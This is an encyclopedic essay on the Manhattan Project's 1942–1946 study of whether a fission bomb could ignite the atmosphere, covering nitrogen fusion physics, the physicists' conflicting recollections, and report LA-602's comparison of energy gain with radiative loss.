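# The Manhattan Project's calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

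## The feared reaction and the people who studied it

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In the summer of 1942, before it had a laboratory to build a bomb in, a few of its physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion could set off a fusion reaction that spread through the atmosphere. The bomb would heat the air around it, the heat might make atomic nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy of that fusion might heat the next layer of air, and so on without limit. This is usually called atmospheric ignition. The physicists concluded that it could not happen. On 16 July 1945 the project exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. In August 1946 three of the physicists set out the reasoning in a secret report, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (LA-602).

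The feared "ignition" of the atmosphere was a nuclear reaction, not ordinary burning. When a fuel burns, its molecules combine with oxygen. Only the outer electrons of the atoms take part, and each molecule releases a few electronvolts, a very small unit of energy. Air has plenty of oxygen but almost nothing for it to burn, and Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) points out that if its gases combined that readily, we would already have seen it happen. Lightning does force some nitrogen and oxygen together, but that reaction absorbs heat, so it stops when the flash does. A nuclear reaction rearranges the protons and neutrons inside the nucleus, and a single one can release millions of electronvolts (MeV). A conventional high explosive reaches at most about 5,000 °C, according to *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, while a fission weapon reaches several tens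 of millions of degrees.

### Fission, fusion and heat

A fission bomb splits heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. When a neutron strikes a nucleus, the nucleus breaks in two and releases about 170 MeV (the figure used at Los Alamos in 1943) and two or three neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them and the chain reaction needs no heat to keep going. It does need nuclei that neutrons can split, and air contains none.

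Fusion joins light nuclei. All nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other, and two of them must almost touch before the short-range nuclear force can pull them together. The energy needed to push them that close is the Coulomb barrier. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) gives a barrier of about 0.3 MeV for deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen. A nitrogen nucleus has seven protons where hydrogen has one, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly at any given distance. Nitrogen nuclei are also bigger and touch while their centers are farther apart, which lowers the barrier somewhat, but it is still roughly 9 MeV.

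Heat supplies the push. Nuclei in a gas collide harder as the gas gets hotter, so physicists often give a temperature as an energy, with 1 MeV corresponding to about 11.6 billion kelvin. In a public article of March 1946, the physicist Hans Bethe put the temperature of the air or water around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees. That is less than a ten-thousandth of an MeV, while the barrier is 9 MeV.

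On that arithmetic nothing should fuse in the Sun either. Bethe (1946) took the centre of an ordinary star to be at about 20 million degrees, which is still under 0.002 MeV. Stars manage it partly because some nuclei in a hot gas move much faster than the average, and partly because quantum mechanics lets a nucleus that cannot climb the barrier tunnel through it. George Gamow, a Russian-born theorist, worked out the odds in the late 1920s. For nuclei that meet at energies well below the barrier, the chance of getting through falls roughly as

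exp(−2πZ₁Z₂e²/ħv)

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the numbers of protons in the two nuclei, e is the charge of a single proton, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and v is the speed at which the nuclei approach each other. The two charges multiply, and they do it inside an exponent. At a collision energy of 0.01 MeV the exponent is about −11 for deuterium and tritium, or odds of around one in fifty thousand. For two nitrogen nuclei at the same energy it is about −1,280, and the odds against have more than 550 digits. But the speed is in the exponent too, so the odds improve very steeply as the gas gets hotter, and a calculation that holds at one temperature cannot simply be carried over to a much higher one.

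Physicists calculate the rate of a nuclear reaction from its cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. They measure it in barns, with one barn equal to 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. A larger cross section means a more likely reaction. The cross section for deuterium and tritium peaks at 5 barns, which Chadwick and colleagues treat as exceptionally high. The rate at which any one nucleus reacts is n⟨σv⟩, where n is the number of target nuclei per cubic centimetre and ⟨σv⟩ is the cross section σ times the speed of approach v, averaged over all the speeds in the gas. Gamow and Edward Teller used this method for stars in 1938, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, and Teller and his co-authors later applied it to air. Nobody had measured σ for two nitrogen nuclei before Trinity, so the physicists had to assume a value.

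### Gains against losses

Fusion in the air would be catastrophic only if it spread, which requires each newly heated region to produce energy faster than it loses it. Otherwise, a patch of air could react for a moment and then cool, much as damp wood chars under a match without catching fire.

The main energy loss is through radiation. Fusion products transfer their energy to the surrounding nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons. When nuclei deflect the electrons, the electrons emit X-rays called bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". In LA-602's model, these X-rays escape and carry their energy away.

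Bethe reported that many scientists had written to ask him why the stars can sustain a nuclear reaction if air and water cannot. He answered that the Sun retains its heat because its temperature falls so gradually from the centre to the surface that radiation moves outward very slowly (over millions of years, Wiescher and Langanke add). A bomb heats a small volume with cold surroundings, so the radiation escapes almost immediately. Bethe thought a reaction could overcome this loss only if it were violent enough to outpace the escaping radiation, or if the bomb heated a very large volume at the same time, which would take far more nuclear explosive than anyone had contemplated.

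Air can be safe from ignition for two different reasons. It may lose energy faster than it gains it at every temperature, in which case no bomb of any size could ignite it. Or gains may overtake losses at some very high temperature that no existing bomb can reach. The physicists argued for both, and it matters a good deal which one their conclusion depends on, because the second holds only until someone designs a bigger bomb.

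### Nitrogen first, hydrogen second

Nitrogen makes up nearly four fifths of the air. Wiescher and Langanke note that its common form, nitrogen-14, breaks up much more easily than oxygen-16, the other main candidate. When two nitrogen-14 nuclei fuse, the most energetically favorable outcome is a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). LA-602 lists the energy released by this reaction as 17.7 MeV. Oxygen would release less energy, and its eight protons create a higher electrical barrier to fusion.

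The second possible reaction was between nitrogen and the ordinary hydrogen in water vapour. Hydrogen has only one proton, so the barrier to this reaction is far lower. Air normally holds little water, but an explosion over the sea might throw up clouds of steam, so the physicists could not ignore the reaction.

Popular accounts often focus on hydrogen instead. Hackaday describes the fear as hydrogen atoms in air and water fusing into helium, and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, which follows a later account by the physicist Arthur Compton, also starts from hydrogen. Ordinary hydrogen makes a very poor explosive because two protons can fuse only if one of them turns into a neutron and emits a positron (a positively charged electron) during the collision, which is extremely rare. Bethe calculated that even at 20 million degrees the reaction would need several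 billion years to use up a star's hydrogen, which makes it at least 10¹⁷ times too slow for an explosion. Deuterium fuses much more readily, but Bethe dismissed it because water contains so little of it.

### The physicists

J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, became director of the bomb work in June 1942, according to the official history quoted in Los Alamos Science (1983). That July he gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley, where the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere came up. From 1943 he ran the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico.

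Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He was already interested in a fusion weapon. In 1941 Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who later built the first nuclear reactor, had suggested to him that a fission explosion might ignite deuterium, an idea that leads naturally to the question of whether it might also ignite the air.

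Hans Bethe, a refugee from Nazi Germany, knew as much as anyone alive about fusion in stars. He made the first estimates of whether air could ignite and thought it extremely unlikely. Oppenheimer then put him in charge of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, a post Teller had expected to get, according to the Linda Hall Library.

Emil Konopinski did the more thorough calculation with Teller. Wiescher and Langanke mistakenly call him Teller's graduate student. According to his obituary in Physics Today (1991), his thesis adviser was George Uhlenbeck at Michigan; he worked with Bethe at Cornell from 1936 to 1938, then taught at Indiana University before joining Fermi's group in Chicago and going on to Berkeley and Los Alamos.

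Cloyd Marvin, listed third on LA-602, had not finished college. The Army drafted him in 1943 and sent him to Los Alamos, where he worked as a technician and did calculations for Fermi. Haverford College's *The Haverford-Oppenheimer Connections* gives his age as 17 or 18 when he co-wrote the paper, but it also gives his birth year as 1925, which would make him about 21.

Arthur Compton directed the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, which developed reactors to make plutonium for the project, and in 1942 he was Oppenheimer's superior. He was also the leading expert on how X-rays scatter off electrons, which affects how hot air loses energy. Oppenheimer told him about the worry in person that summer.

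The six men who checked the danger formed a small circle, and all of them were employed on the bomb that might cause it. Konopinski had been Bethe's research fellow, and Teller and Bethe had both worked on the energy of stars before the war. The group had the right expertise, perhaps the best available anywhere.

### What survives

Documents from before the Trinity test are scarce. Oppenheimer summarized the Berkeley discussions in a memorandum dated 20 August 1942, which Chadwick and colleagues use to trace the early history of fusion research. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the atmosphere in 1943, but it remains unpublished. LA-602 is the fullest technical account, but it dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test had settled the matter in practice. Its argument probably resembles what its authors had worked out earlier, but it doesn't record exactly what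 anyone knew on the morning of the explosion. It stayed secret until 1979. David Hawkins wrote the laboratory's official history as an insider in 1946 and 1947. Bethe also wrote an article in 1946, but his aim was to reassure a public that had begun to worry about the coming naval bomb tests in the Pacific.

Almost all the evidence about who was frightened, and for how long, comes from later recollections. Compton told his version in a memoir and in a 1959 magazine interview. Bethe gave his to the journalist John Horgan in 1991, nearly half a century after the Berkeley meeting. In the transcript Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls Teller asking about two nitrogen nuclei turning into oxygen and carbon. That reaction is possible, but LA-602 focuses on a different one. Either Teller put the question differently in 1942 or Bethe misremembered it, and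 there is no available evidence to settle which.

Later recollections can be more accurate than earlier ones. Konopinski was the first to suggest tritium as a fusion fuel, at the same Berkeley meeting. Teller wrote in 1955 that this had been "a mere guess". In a taped interview in 1986, Konopinski recalled knowing from pre-war work that deuterium reacts better with tritium than with itself. Chadwick and colleagues at first assumed that he was confused, since the first measurement they knew of dated from 1943. They then found a neglected 1938 paper by Arthur Ruhlig that reported such an effect and thanked Bethe, Konopinski's supervisor until that year, for a private communication. The link to Konopinski is circumstantial, but it favours his account, recorded 44 years after the meeting, over Teller's, recorded 13 years after it.

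The episode raises two questions. The first is whether the physicists' answer was sound when they relied on it, which depends on nuclear physics and on how far anyone should trust a calculation that nobody has been able to test. The second is whether they were the right people to act on it, given that everyone on Earth shared the risk and hardly anyone knew of it. Even if the calculation was sound, the second question remains open, and it is the main reason the episode has come up again in arguments about the companies now building advanced AI.

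## How the question was raised and answered, 1942 to July 1945

Oppenheimer's theorists met in two dormer rooms at the top of Berkeley's Le Conte Hall. HistoryNet dates the start of the seminar to the second week of July 1942, while Seidel (1992), in *The Berkeley summer study*, puts it in June. The group included Bethe, Teller, Konopinski, John Van Vleck, Felix Bloch, Richard Tolman and Robert Serber, a former postdoctoral student of Oppenheimer's who had spent the spring in Berkeley working on the theory of the bomb. They met to judge whether a fission bomb was feasible, but Serber (1992), in *The Los Alamos Primer*, remembered that they soon regarded that as settled and wanted to talk about something more interesting.

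### Teller's question and Bethe's reply

Teller's idea for a fusion weapon, later called the Super at Los Alamos, was a large vessel of deuterium ignited by a fission bomb. The reaction would run through the deuterium much as a detonation runs through TNT. In a comment printed in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that Teller raised the danger to the atmosphere after he had presented the Super. That order helps to explain the alarm. Bethe told Horgan in a 1991 interview that in 1942 the group thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, and only later found out how hard it was.

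Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and called it a terrible possibility. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus, Bethe said that he himself had not believed it "from the first minute" and that he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Nautilus does not identify the assumptions, but Serber's account of the same weeks suggests what one of them may have been.

Serber wrote that Teller would arrive each morning with a new scheme for the Super, and Bethe would have found the flaw by the next day. For one of these schemes, Teller had calculated how much energy the burning fuel would release and how hot that would make the gas, but he hadn't allowed for radiation. A very hot gas fills with X-rays, whose energy per unit volume rises with the fourth power of the temperature, so much of the heat Teller was relying on to keep the fuel burning would go into radiation.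 Bethe then found that the gas would lose heat even faster because fast electrons collide with the radiation and pass energy to it, a process the group called the inverse Compton effect, after Arthur Compton. According to Serber, Teller's scheme never really recovered.

Serber doesn't claim that Teller forgot about radiation in air, though Teller may have if he forgot about it in deuterium. Serber wrote only that Bethe "put in the numbers" and showed that ignition couldn't happen. Bethe told Horgan that he had instead checked whether two nitrogen nuclei could overcome their electrical repulsion and react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely".

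Serber insisted that it was a question "only for a few hours". A later account gives an even shorter time. Spivey (2023), in *The Los Alamos Primer*, an article in a Los Alamos magazine, quotes a scientist at the laboratory as saying that Bethe went away and came back an hour later with the word "rubbish". Bethe's own version suggests that the question stayed open longer. He thought that Teller was convinced very quickly, but Oppenheimer only after returning from a visit to Compton, who was some two thousand miles away.

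### The journey to Michigan

Compton described the meeting in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, and later authors have mostly followed him. He was on a short holiday with his wife and son at a lakeside house in Michigan when Oppenheimer telephoned to say he had to come and talk. Oppenheimer came by train, and Compton met him at the station and drove him to the lake, where nobody could overhear them. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the two men concluded that they needed further experiments to confirm that there would be no runaway reaction in the air. They decided, according to Nautilus, to continue with the bomb while they tried to work out the size of the risk, because the Germans might be building one. The two accounts are compatible, and the men did not stop the work in either.

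Bethe said in 1982 that in Oppenheimer's place he wouldn't have bothered to go to Michigan to see Compton. By his account, Oppenheimer left before he had accepted Bethe's result, and perhaps before he knew of it. If Bethe was right, Compton heard the question from a worried man who could not yet answer it, which may be why it stayed with Compton for so long.

Sources disagree about the year of Oppenheimer's trip to see Compton. Wiescher and Langanke, who draw on Compton's memoir, say he left from Berkeley in the summer of 1942. Nautilus gives July 1943 and says he came from Los Alamos. Becker Medical Library's web article *Oppenheimer* also gives July 1943, citing a 1959 magazine piece in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Compton. The later date probably originated in Buck's piece.

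The evidence for 1942 is much better. Bethe placed Oppenheimer's trip in that year, in the same episode as Teller's question. Compton was Oppenheimer's superior in the summer of 1942, which gave Oppenheimer a reason to go to him. A year later Oppenheimer was running Los Alamos under General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, and would have had less reason to cross the country to consult Compton. Compton also remembered Oppenheimer explaining, as if it were news, that light nuclei could release energy by fusing and that a fission bomb might be hot enough to make them do it. Nautilus calls this odd because physicists had known about fusion for years, but it is less odd if Compton was hearing for the first time about the fusion bomb that Teller had just proposed in Berkeley.

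Teller's account also supports a 1942 meeting between the two men. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded recollections, he said that Compton considered the danger one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate place to work. According to the official history excerpted in Los Alamos Science, the decision to form a new project had been made by October 1942, so a conversation in July 1943 would have come too late to influence it. The history gives more ordinary reasons for the decision, chiefly that the research lacked a single organisation in one place. Teller may have exaggerated how much the fear of ignition mattered, but the order of events he described still requires a meeting in 1942.

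### Why the question kept returning

Serber wrote that Oppenheimer's "big mistake" was to mention the matter to Compton in a telephone call, and that Compton "didn't have enough sense to shut up about it". The question then got into a document that went to Washington. Every so often someone there noticed it and sent it back down the chain of command, and the physicists had to answer it again. Serber didn't identify the document or its readers.

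This account is believable because security rules restricted the calculations to a few people, while a one-line warning in a memorandum could reach people who had no means of checking it. Bethe explained Compton's lasting unease in much the same way, saying that Compton hadn't seen Bethe's estimate or the better calculation that Konopinski made later.

This account also suited the men who gave it. Serber was writing fifty years later, in a preface that calls Teller "a disaster to any organization", and he had little reason to make one of Teller's worries sound reasonable. Bethe had spent years rebutting popular articles about the end of the world. Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was "pretty sick of this issue" and was playing down both the effort spent on it and the concern that remained in 1945. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* that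 the physicists had worried more than they later admitted. Wellerstein doesn't fully accept Ellsberg's argument, but he agrees that nobody at the time could dismiss the question as nonsense so easily. Seidel, who wrote for Los Alamos readers and didn't dispute Bethe's physics, still described a worry that was "not entirely extinguished until the Trinity test".

Teller and Konopinski returned to the question at Los Alamos, which is the best reason to doubt that it was settled in an afternoon. They may have been dissatisfied with Bethe's estimate, or officials in Washington may have kept asking. Either would explain why a laboratory short of theorists spent time on the question.

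### Konopinski's work and the missing report

Teller described this work as part of his move away from the main line of bomb design. The laboratory needed someone to calculate how the plutonium bomb would implode, and the job eventually went to Rudolf Peierls, who came with the British scientists. Teller preferred to work on other problems, including the question from Berkeley, with a group of about half a dozen people, among them Konopinski. He said they made "very thorough estimates" and proved, "I think sufficiently", that the air could not ignite.

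Teller remembered the physics differently from Bethe, who spoke of oxygen and carbon. Teller's worry was that colliding nitrogen nuclei would give off neutrons, which could then spread the reaction through the nitrogen. LA-602 concentrates on neither possibility. The group could have considered several outcomes at different times, but the disagreement is a reason not to reconstruct the wartime calculation from anyone's later description.

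Like Bethe, Teller thought the sea held too little heavy hydrogen to be a danger. He was glad that others had further studied whether the air could ignite after the war, through measurements at Oak Ridge and new calculations by the physicist Lowell Wood. He said their work had raised the assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions". He gave no derivation for either number, and both seem to express confidence. Still, he described the wartime result as something later work could usefully strengthen, which Bethe never did.

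The date of the Los Alamos work is uncertain. Teller introduces it after the arrival of the British, who began to reach Los Alamos at the end of 1943. Yet the report that he and Konopinski apparently wrote is supposedly numbered LA-001 and dated 1943. Wellerstein has found references to this report but has never seen it. The number is doubtful because Los Alamos gave LA-1 to the *Primer*, the notes of five lectures that Serber gave to new arrivals in April 1943. Serber and Spivey both describe the *Primer* as the laboratory's first technical report, and two reports are unlikely to have shared the first number in the series.

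Someone may have copied the number wrongly, or the paper may have been an informal one from before the numbering began. Someone may also have attached a reference to the *Primer* to the wrong subject, although none of the *Primer*'s twenty-two section headings concerns fusion or the atmosphere. Bethe's recollection that Konopinski wrote "one or two very good papers" would fit an early report followed by LA-602 or LA-602 alone equally well.

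LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, more than a year after Trinity, but a common version of the story has it finished six months before the test. Nautilus doesn't give the earlier date, but it describes the report circulating at Los Alamos as if this were part of the preparations for the bomb. The mistake matters because it presents a paper completed in peacetime, by people who already knew the outcome of the test, as the assurance on which the test went ahead. Nautilus also says the government declassified the report in 1973, while Wiescher and Langanke say 1979.

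Concern about the naval tests planned for 1946 may have prompted LA-602. The tests included at least one explosion under water, and early that year Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who specialised in high pressures, wrote to Bethe about the danger that the water might react. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, passed the letter to Groves on 13 March. Two days later Bethe published an article denying that air or water could explode, and LA-602 followed in August. The timing suggests a connection, but nobody has yet produced a document that shows one.

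### The morning of the test

Shortly before the Trinity test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. In a fuller version of the story, he also offered odds on whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* treats the wager as a joke among colleagues who already knew that ignition was impossible. Bethe, who thought a few people might have accepted the bet, said that Fermi didn't believe in the danger and wanted to relieve the tension.

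The wager is little evidence of what anyone believed. Betting on ignition would have been foolish at any odds, whatever the real risk, because the winner could never have collected. The wager does show that the idea was still circulating three years after Bethe had refuted it, and that the people waiting in the desert knew it well enough to find it funny.

When the bomb went off, Bethe was thinking about the initiator, not about igniting the atmosphere. He had helped design this small device at the centre of the bomb, which had to release a burst of neutrons at the right instant, and he was afraid that it would fail and the test would fizzle. When Horgan asked whether he had been completely certain that the air would not ignite, Bethe said yes.

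James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, helped oversee the project from Washington. He had expected a quick, bright flash, but when the bomb exploded at 5:30 a.m. with the force of 18,600 tons of TNT, the white light seemed to him to fill the sky and last for seconds. In notes written soon afterwards, he recorded his "instantaneous reaction" that something had gone wrong and that the thermonuclear transformation of the atmosphere "had actually occurred". He added that people had once discussed this possibility and had joked about it a few minutes earlier.

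The physicist I. I. Rabi, watching from about ten miles away, also noticed the length of the flash. He estimated that it lasted two seconds, but remembered wishing that it would stop. In his account, which Richard Rhodes quotes in the introduction to Serber's book, Rabi describes a ball of fire that grew, rolled and seemed to come towards him.

Conant's notes are better evidence than most of what survives, because he wrote them soon after the event and had nothing to gain by admitting to a fright. They also fit a pattern in which the physicists had reassured one another much more thoroughly than they had reassured the men above them. Bethe, who had done the calculation himself, never thought of ignition that morning, but Conant, who knew the danger as something physicists had discussed and then joked about, thought of it at once. Compton heard about it from Oppenheimer at the lake and, by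 Bethe's account, never quite got over it.

### Teller's letter of October 1945

On 31 October 1945, three and a half months after Trinity, Teller wrote to Fermi to answer a list of likely questions about the Super, including whether it might ignite the atmosphere. He replied that "careful considerations and calculations" had shown "not the remotest possibility" of it, and explained that the Super would concentrate energy no more densely than an atomic bomb did. He added that, in his opinion, the risk had been greater at the first test because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts".

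This sentence counts against Bethe's 1991 view that the matter was absolutely clear before the test. Teller had worked on the calculation, and he was writing privately to a physicist who could judge what he said. But he also wanted the government to build the Super, which gave him a motive to make the position in July sound doubtful, since his assurance in October would then look more solid. Wellerstein has made this point about the letter, and it is a fair one.

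Even so, Teller's remark is hard to attribute to salesmanship alone, because the physics supports it. Before Trinity, nobody had observed the temperature of an atomic explosion. In October the physicists still had no measured cross section for nitrogen, which Oak Ridge supplied only in the 1950s. But the "known facts" now included three atomic explosions in the air, one in New Mexico and two over Japan, none of which had affected the atmosphere beyond what people expected. Part of Teller's greater confidence in October must therefore have come from these explosions, evidence that nobody had before the Trinity test on 16 July.

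### What the wartime calculation contained

Teller's letter refers to calculations that existed ten months before the date on LA-602, so the 1946 report cannot have been the first attempt at the problem. The letter, the references to a 1943 paper, and the recollections of Bethe and Teller make it close to certain that Los Alamos had some detailed calculation during the war. Teller already knew the method from his work on stars.

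The official history leaves it unclear how much the physicists had established before Trinity. David Hawkins wrote the first volume of what became Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, which covers the laboratory up to August 1945. Nautilus quotes his summary that "no matter how high the temperature", the air would lose energy faster than fusion could produce it. If that was the wartime result, the physicists knew before Trinity that no bomb of any size could ignite the air. But Hawkins wrote around the time of LA-602 or just after it, and his account closely follows that report's argument. He may have been describing what the physicists had established in 1943 or 1944, or he may equally have put the latest version of the argument into his account of that earlier period.

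Wiescher and Langanke give a narrower account of Bethe's early estimates, in which he concluded that the Trinity bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure needed for ignition. That was a sufficient reason to go ahead with Trinity, but not with much larger bombs. In July 1945, the conclusion still depended on a prediction about conditions inside an explosion that no one had yet seen.

Bethe had what he needed for the broader argument by the summer of 1942, when he cited the loss of heat to radiation as an objection to Teller's deuterium scheme. Sometime between then and August 1946, he or his colleagues applied the same reasoning to air and compared energy losses with gains over a wide range of temperatures. It remains uncertain whether they had done this by the morning of the Trinity test, what cross section they assumed, and what margin they found.

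## The calculation in report LA-602

LA-602 compares how fast fusion would add energy to hot air with how fast the air would lose it, across a range of temperatures. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found no temperature at which the gain exceeded the loss. But at about 10 MeV (116 billion degrees), near the top of their range, the loss exceeded the gain by only about 60 per cent. They called this the only "disquieting feature" of the result.

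### Why trapping the heat would not help

The three physicists assumed that the X-rays from hot air escape, because air is very transparent to them. A large enough fireball might trap its own X-rays and stay hot, as the Sun does. Wiescher and Langanke note that the Trinity fireball was opaque 16 milliseconds after the explosion, which trapped its radiation and kept the heat inside. By then, however, it was far cooler than the air in LA-602's calculation. In cooler air the nuclei still hold some of their electrons, which absorb radiation that hotter air lets through.

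LA-602 has an answer to this objection that doesn't depend on how transparent the air is. Air that trapped its radiation would have to fill with X-rays, like the fuel in Teller's deuterium scheme, and the physicists wrote that the reaction would produce many orders of magnitude too little energy for that. As a check, suppose that all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air fused and none of the energy escaped. The trapped radiation would reach about 0.0014 MeV, or 16 million degrees, and at that temperature two nitrogen nuclei practically never fuse.

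So a reaction in air could keep going only if the nuclei stayed far hotter than the radiation around them. The air would then constantly lose energy to radiation, and fusion would have to replace that energy as fast as it was lost.

### Exaggerating the danger

Nobody had measured some of the quantities needed for this comparison. Where the physicists were unsure, their stated policy was to exaggerate the danger. For instance, they assumed that the products of each reaction deposit all their energy on the spot, although some would escape into cold air. They also assumed that this energy goes first to other nuclei, where it can cause more fusion, and only then to the electrons, which radiate it away.

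LA-602 is therefore an attempt to show that air could not ignite even if every doubtful quantity had the worst value it could reasonably have, rather than a prediction of how hot air would behave. The safety factor is a ratio of two rates, the loss divided by the gain, and not a probability. A factor of 1.6 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of disaster, and the report gives no estimate of that chance.

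### How fast nitrogen could supply energy

Two nitrogen-14 nuclei can react in several ways. They release the most energy, about 27 MeV, if they merge into a single silicon-28 nucleus. But that nucleus would have to shed the energy as a gamma ray, which happens rarely, and the gamma ray would carry the energy away instead of heating the nearby air. The physicists therefore set this reaction aside and used the next most energetic one, which produces a magnesium-24 nucleus and an alpha particle. They assumed that every reaction releases as much energy as this one, 17.7 MeV, although many would release less. Modern values for the nuclear masses give a similar figure, 17.2 MeV.

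The physicists used the size of the nuclei instead of a measured cross section. Two nitrogen nuclei touch when their centres are about 8 × 10⁻¹³ centimetres apart, and a circle with that radius has an area of 2 barns. The physicists assumed that any two nuclei on paths that would bring them this close would react. This assumption ignores the Coulomb barrier, which in reality would turn most slower nuclei back before they touched.

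Two barns was a reasonable worst case for nitrogen, even though deuterium and tritium, which are much smaller, reach 5 barns. They reach it because slow, light nuclei behave as waves far wider than the nuclei themselves. Two nitrogen nuclei colliding in air at 10 MeV have a wavelength several times shorter than the distance at which they touch, so their size comes close to setting a true upper limit. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, calls the estimate crude but thinks it most likely gave a reliable upper limit.

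The rest is multiplication. Air holds about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre. At a temperature of 1 MeV two of them approach each other at an average of 5.9 × 10⁸ centimetres per second, about 2 per cent of the speed of light. Multiplying these figures by 2 barns gives the rate n⟨σv⟩ at which each nucleus reacts, about 47,000 times a second. Every reaction uses up two nuclei, so each contributes half of the 17.7 MeV, and the gain comes to 0.42 MeV per microsecond for each nitrogen nucleus. The speed of the nuclei rises with the square root of the temperature, and the gain rises with it:

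gain = 0.42 √Tₙ MeV per microsecond

where Tₙ is the temperature of the nuclei in MeV.

The physicists also did the calculation with a more realistic cross section. They kept the value of 2 barns for collisions with enough energy to clear the Coulomb barrier, and reduced it for less energetic collisions according to Gamow's probability of tunnelling. The table gives the gain from the formula above and the share of collisions that clear the barrier at each temperature.

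| Temperature of the nuclei | Gain per nitrogen nucleus if every collision reacts | Collisions that clear the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MeV | 0.42 MeV per microsecond | about 0.2% |
| 2 MeV | 0.59 MeV per microsecond | about 7% |
| 5 MeV | 0.94 MeV per microsecond | about half |
| 10 MeV | 1.33 MeV per microsecond | nearly 80% |

Tunnelling adds some reactions to those in the last column but doesn't change the pattern. Allowing for the barrier greatly reduces the number of reactions at 1 MeV but has little effect at 10 MeV, where most collisions have enough energy to clear it. The assumption that every collision reacts is therefore very pessimistic for moderately hot air but only slightly pessimistic at the temperature where the safety factor is smallest.

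### Protons and secondary reactions

The physicists then asked whether anything else in the air could add much to this gain. Their main concern was the protons (hydrogen nuclei) in steam. A proton can join a nitrogen-14 nucleus to make oxygen-15, which releases about 7 MeV, mostly as a gamma ray. It can also split nitrogen-15 into carbon-12 and an alpha particle, which releases about 5 MeV, but fewer than one nitrogen nucleus in 250 is nitrogen-15. Because a proton is smaller than a nitrogen nucleus, the physicists expected its geometric cross section with nitrogen to be about 1 barn, half of what they had already allowed for two nitrogen nuclei. They concluded that protons could not add significantly to the gain.

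The products of the first reactions might also react with fresh nitrogen while they were still moving fast. Many of these products would be protons, and the same argument applies to them. The physicists had measurements for neutrons and alpha particles. Both react readily with nitrogen only at certain widely spaced energies, and even at those energies the cross section is only about an eighth of a barn, a sixteenth of the 2 barns they had assumed for reactions between two nitrogen nuclei.

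These measurements are the strongest part of the argument about energy gain. They don't test the reaction that mattered most, but they show that actual reactions with nitrogen can fall well below a generous estimate.

### How fast hot air loses energy

Bremsstrahlung, the main energy loss, increases with the square of the nuclear charge, so an electron radiates 49 times as strongly among nitrogen nuclei as among the same number of hydrogen nuclei. Nitrogen also has seven times as many electrons per nucleus as hydrogen.

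Engineers trying to build fusion reactors face the same loss. According to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017), it is the main factor in deciding how hot, dense and large a fusion plasma must be to ignite. These engineers use deuterium and tritium, which have the smallest possible charge. As a fusion fuel, air has both a very high barrier and very heavy losses.

For electrons moving well below the speed of light, the loss for each nitrogen nucleus and its seven electrons is

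loss = 1.7 √Tₑ MeV per microsecond

where Tₑ is the temperature of the electrons in MeV. This has the same form as the gain, with a number four times as large. If the electrons were as hot as the nuclei, air would therefore lose energy at least four times as fast as it gained it, at any temperature, even if every collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction. At high temperatures the ratio would be larger still, because electrons close to the speed of light radiate more than this formula allows.

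But the electrons are cooler than the nuclei, and this difference is the source of the danger. Fusion heats the nuclei first. A nitrogen nucleus is about 26,000 times as heavy as an electron, so it loses very little energy in each collision with one. The transfer also becomes less effective as the electrons get hotter, since fast electrons spend less time near each nucleus. The electrons settle at the temperature at which they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it.

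When the nuclei are at 10 MeV, the electrons are at only about half an MeV. At that electron energy, the simple formula gives a loss of 1.2 MeV per microsecond, slightly less than the gain of 1.33. On those figures the air would ignite. The physicists avoided this result by using the relativistic theory, which applies to particles moving close to the speed of light. It raises the loss to about 2.1 MeV per microsecond, which gives the safety factor of 1.6.

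They included the correction because electrons at half an MeV move at close to the speed of light, not to rescue the answer. Bethe and Walter Heitler had published the relativistic theory of bremsstrahlung in 1934, and physicists understood it far better than they understood collisions between nitrogen nuclei. Still, at the top of the temperature range the result depends on this correction, which nearly doubles the energy loss, and on a calculation of how quickly heat passes from nuclei to electrons.

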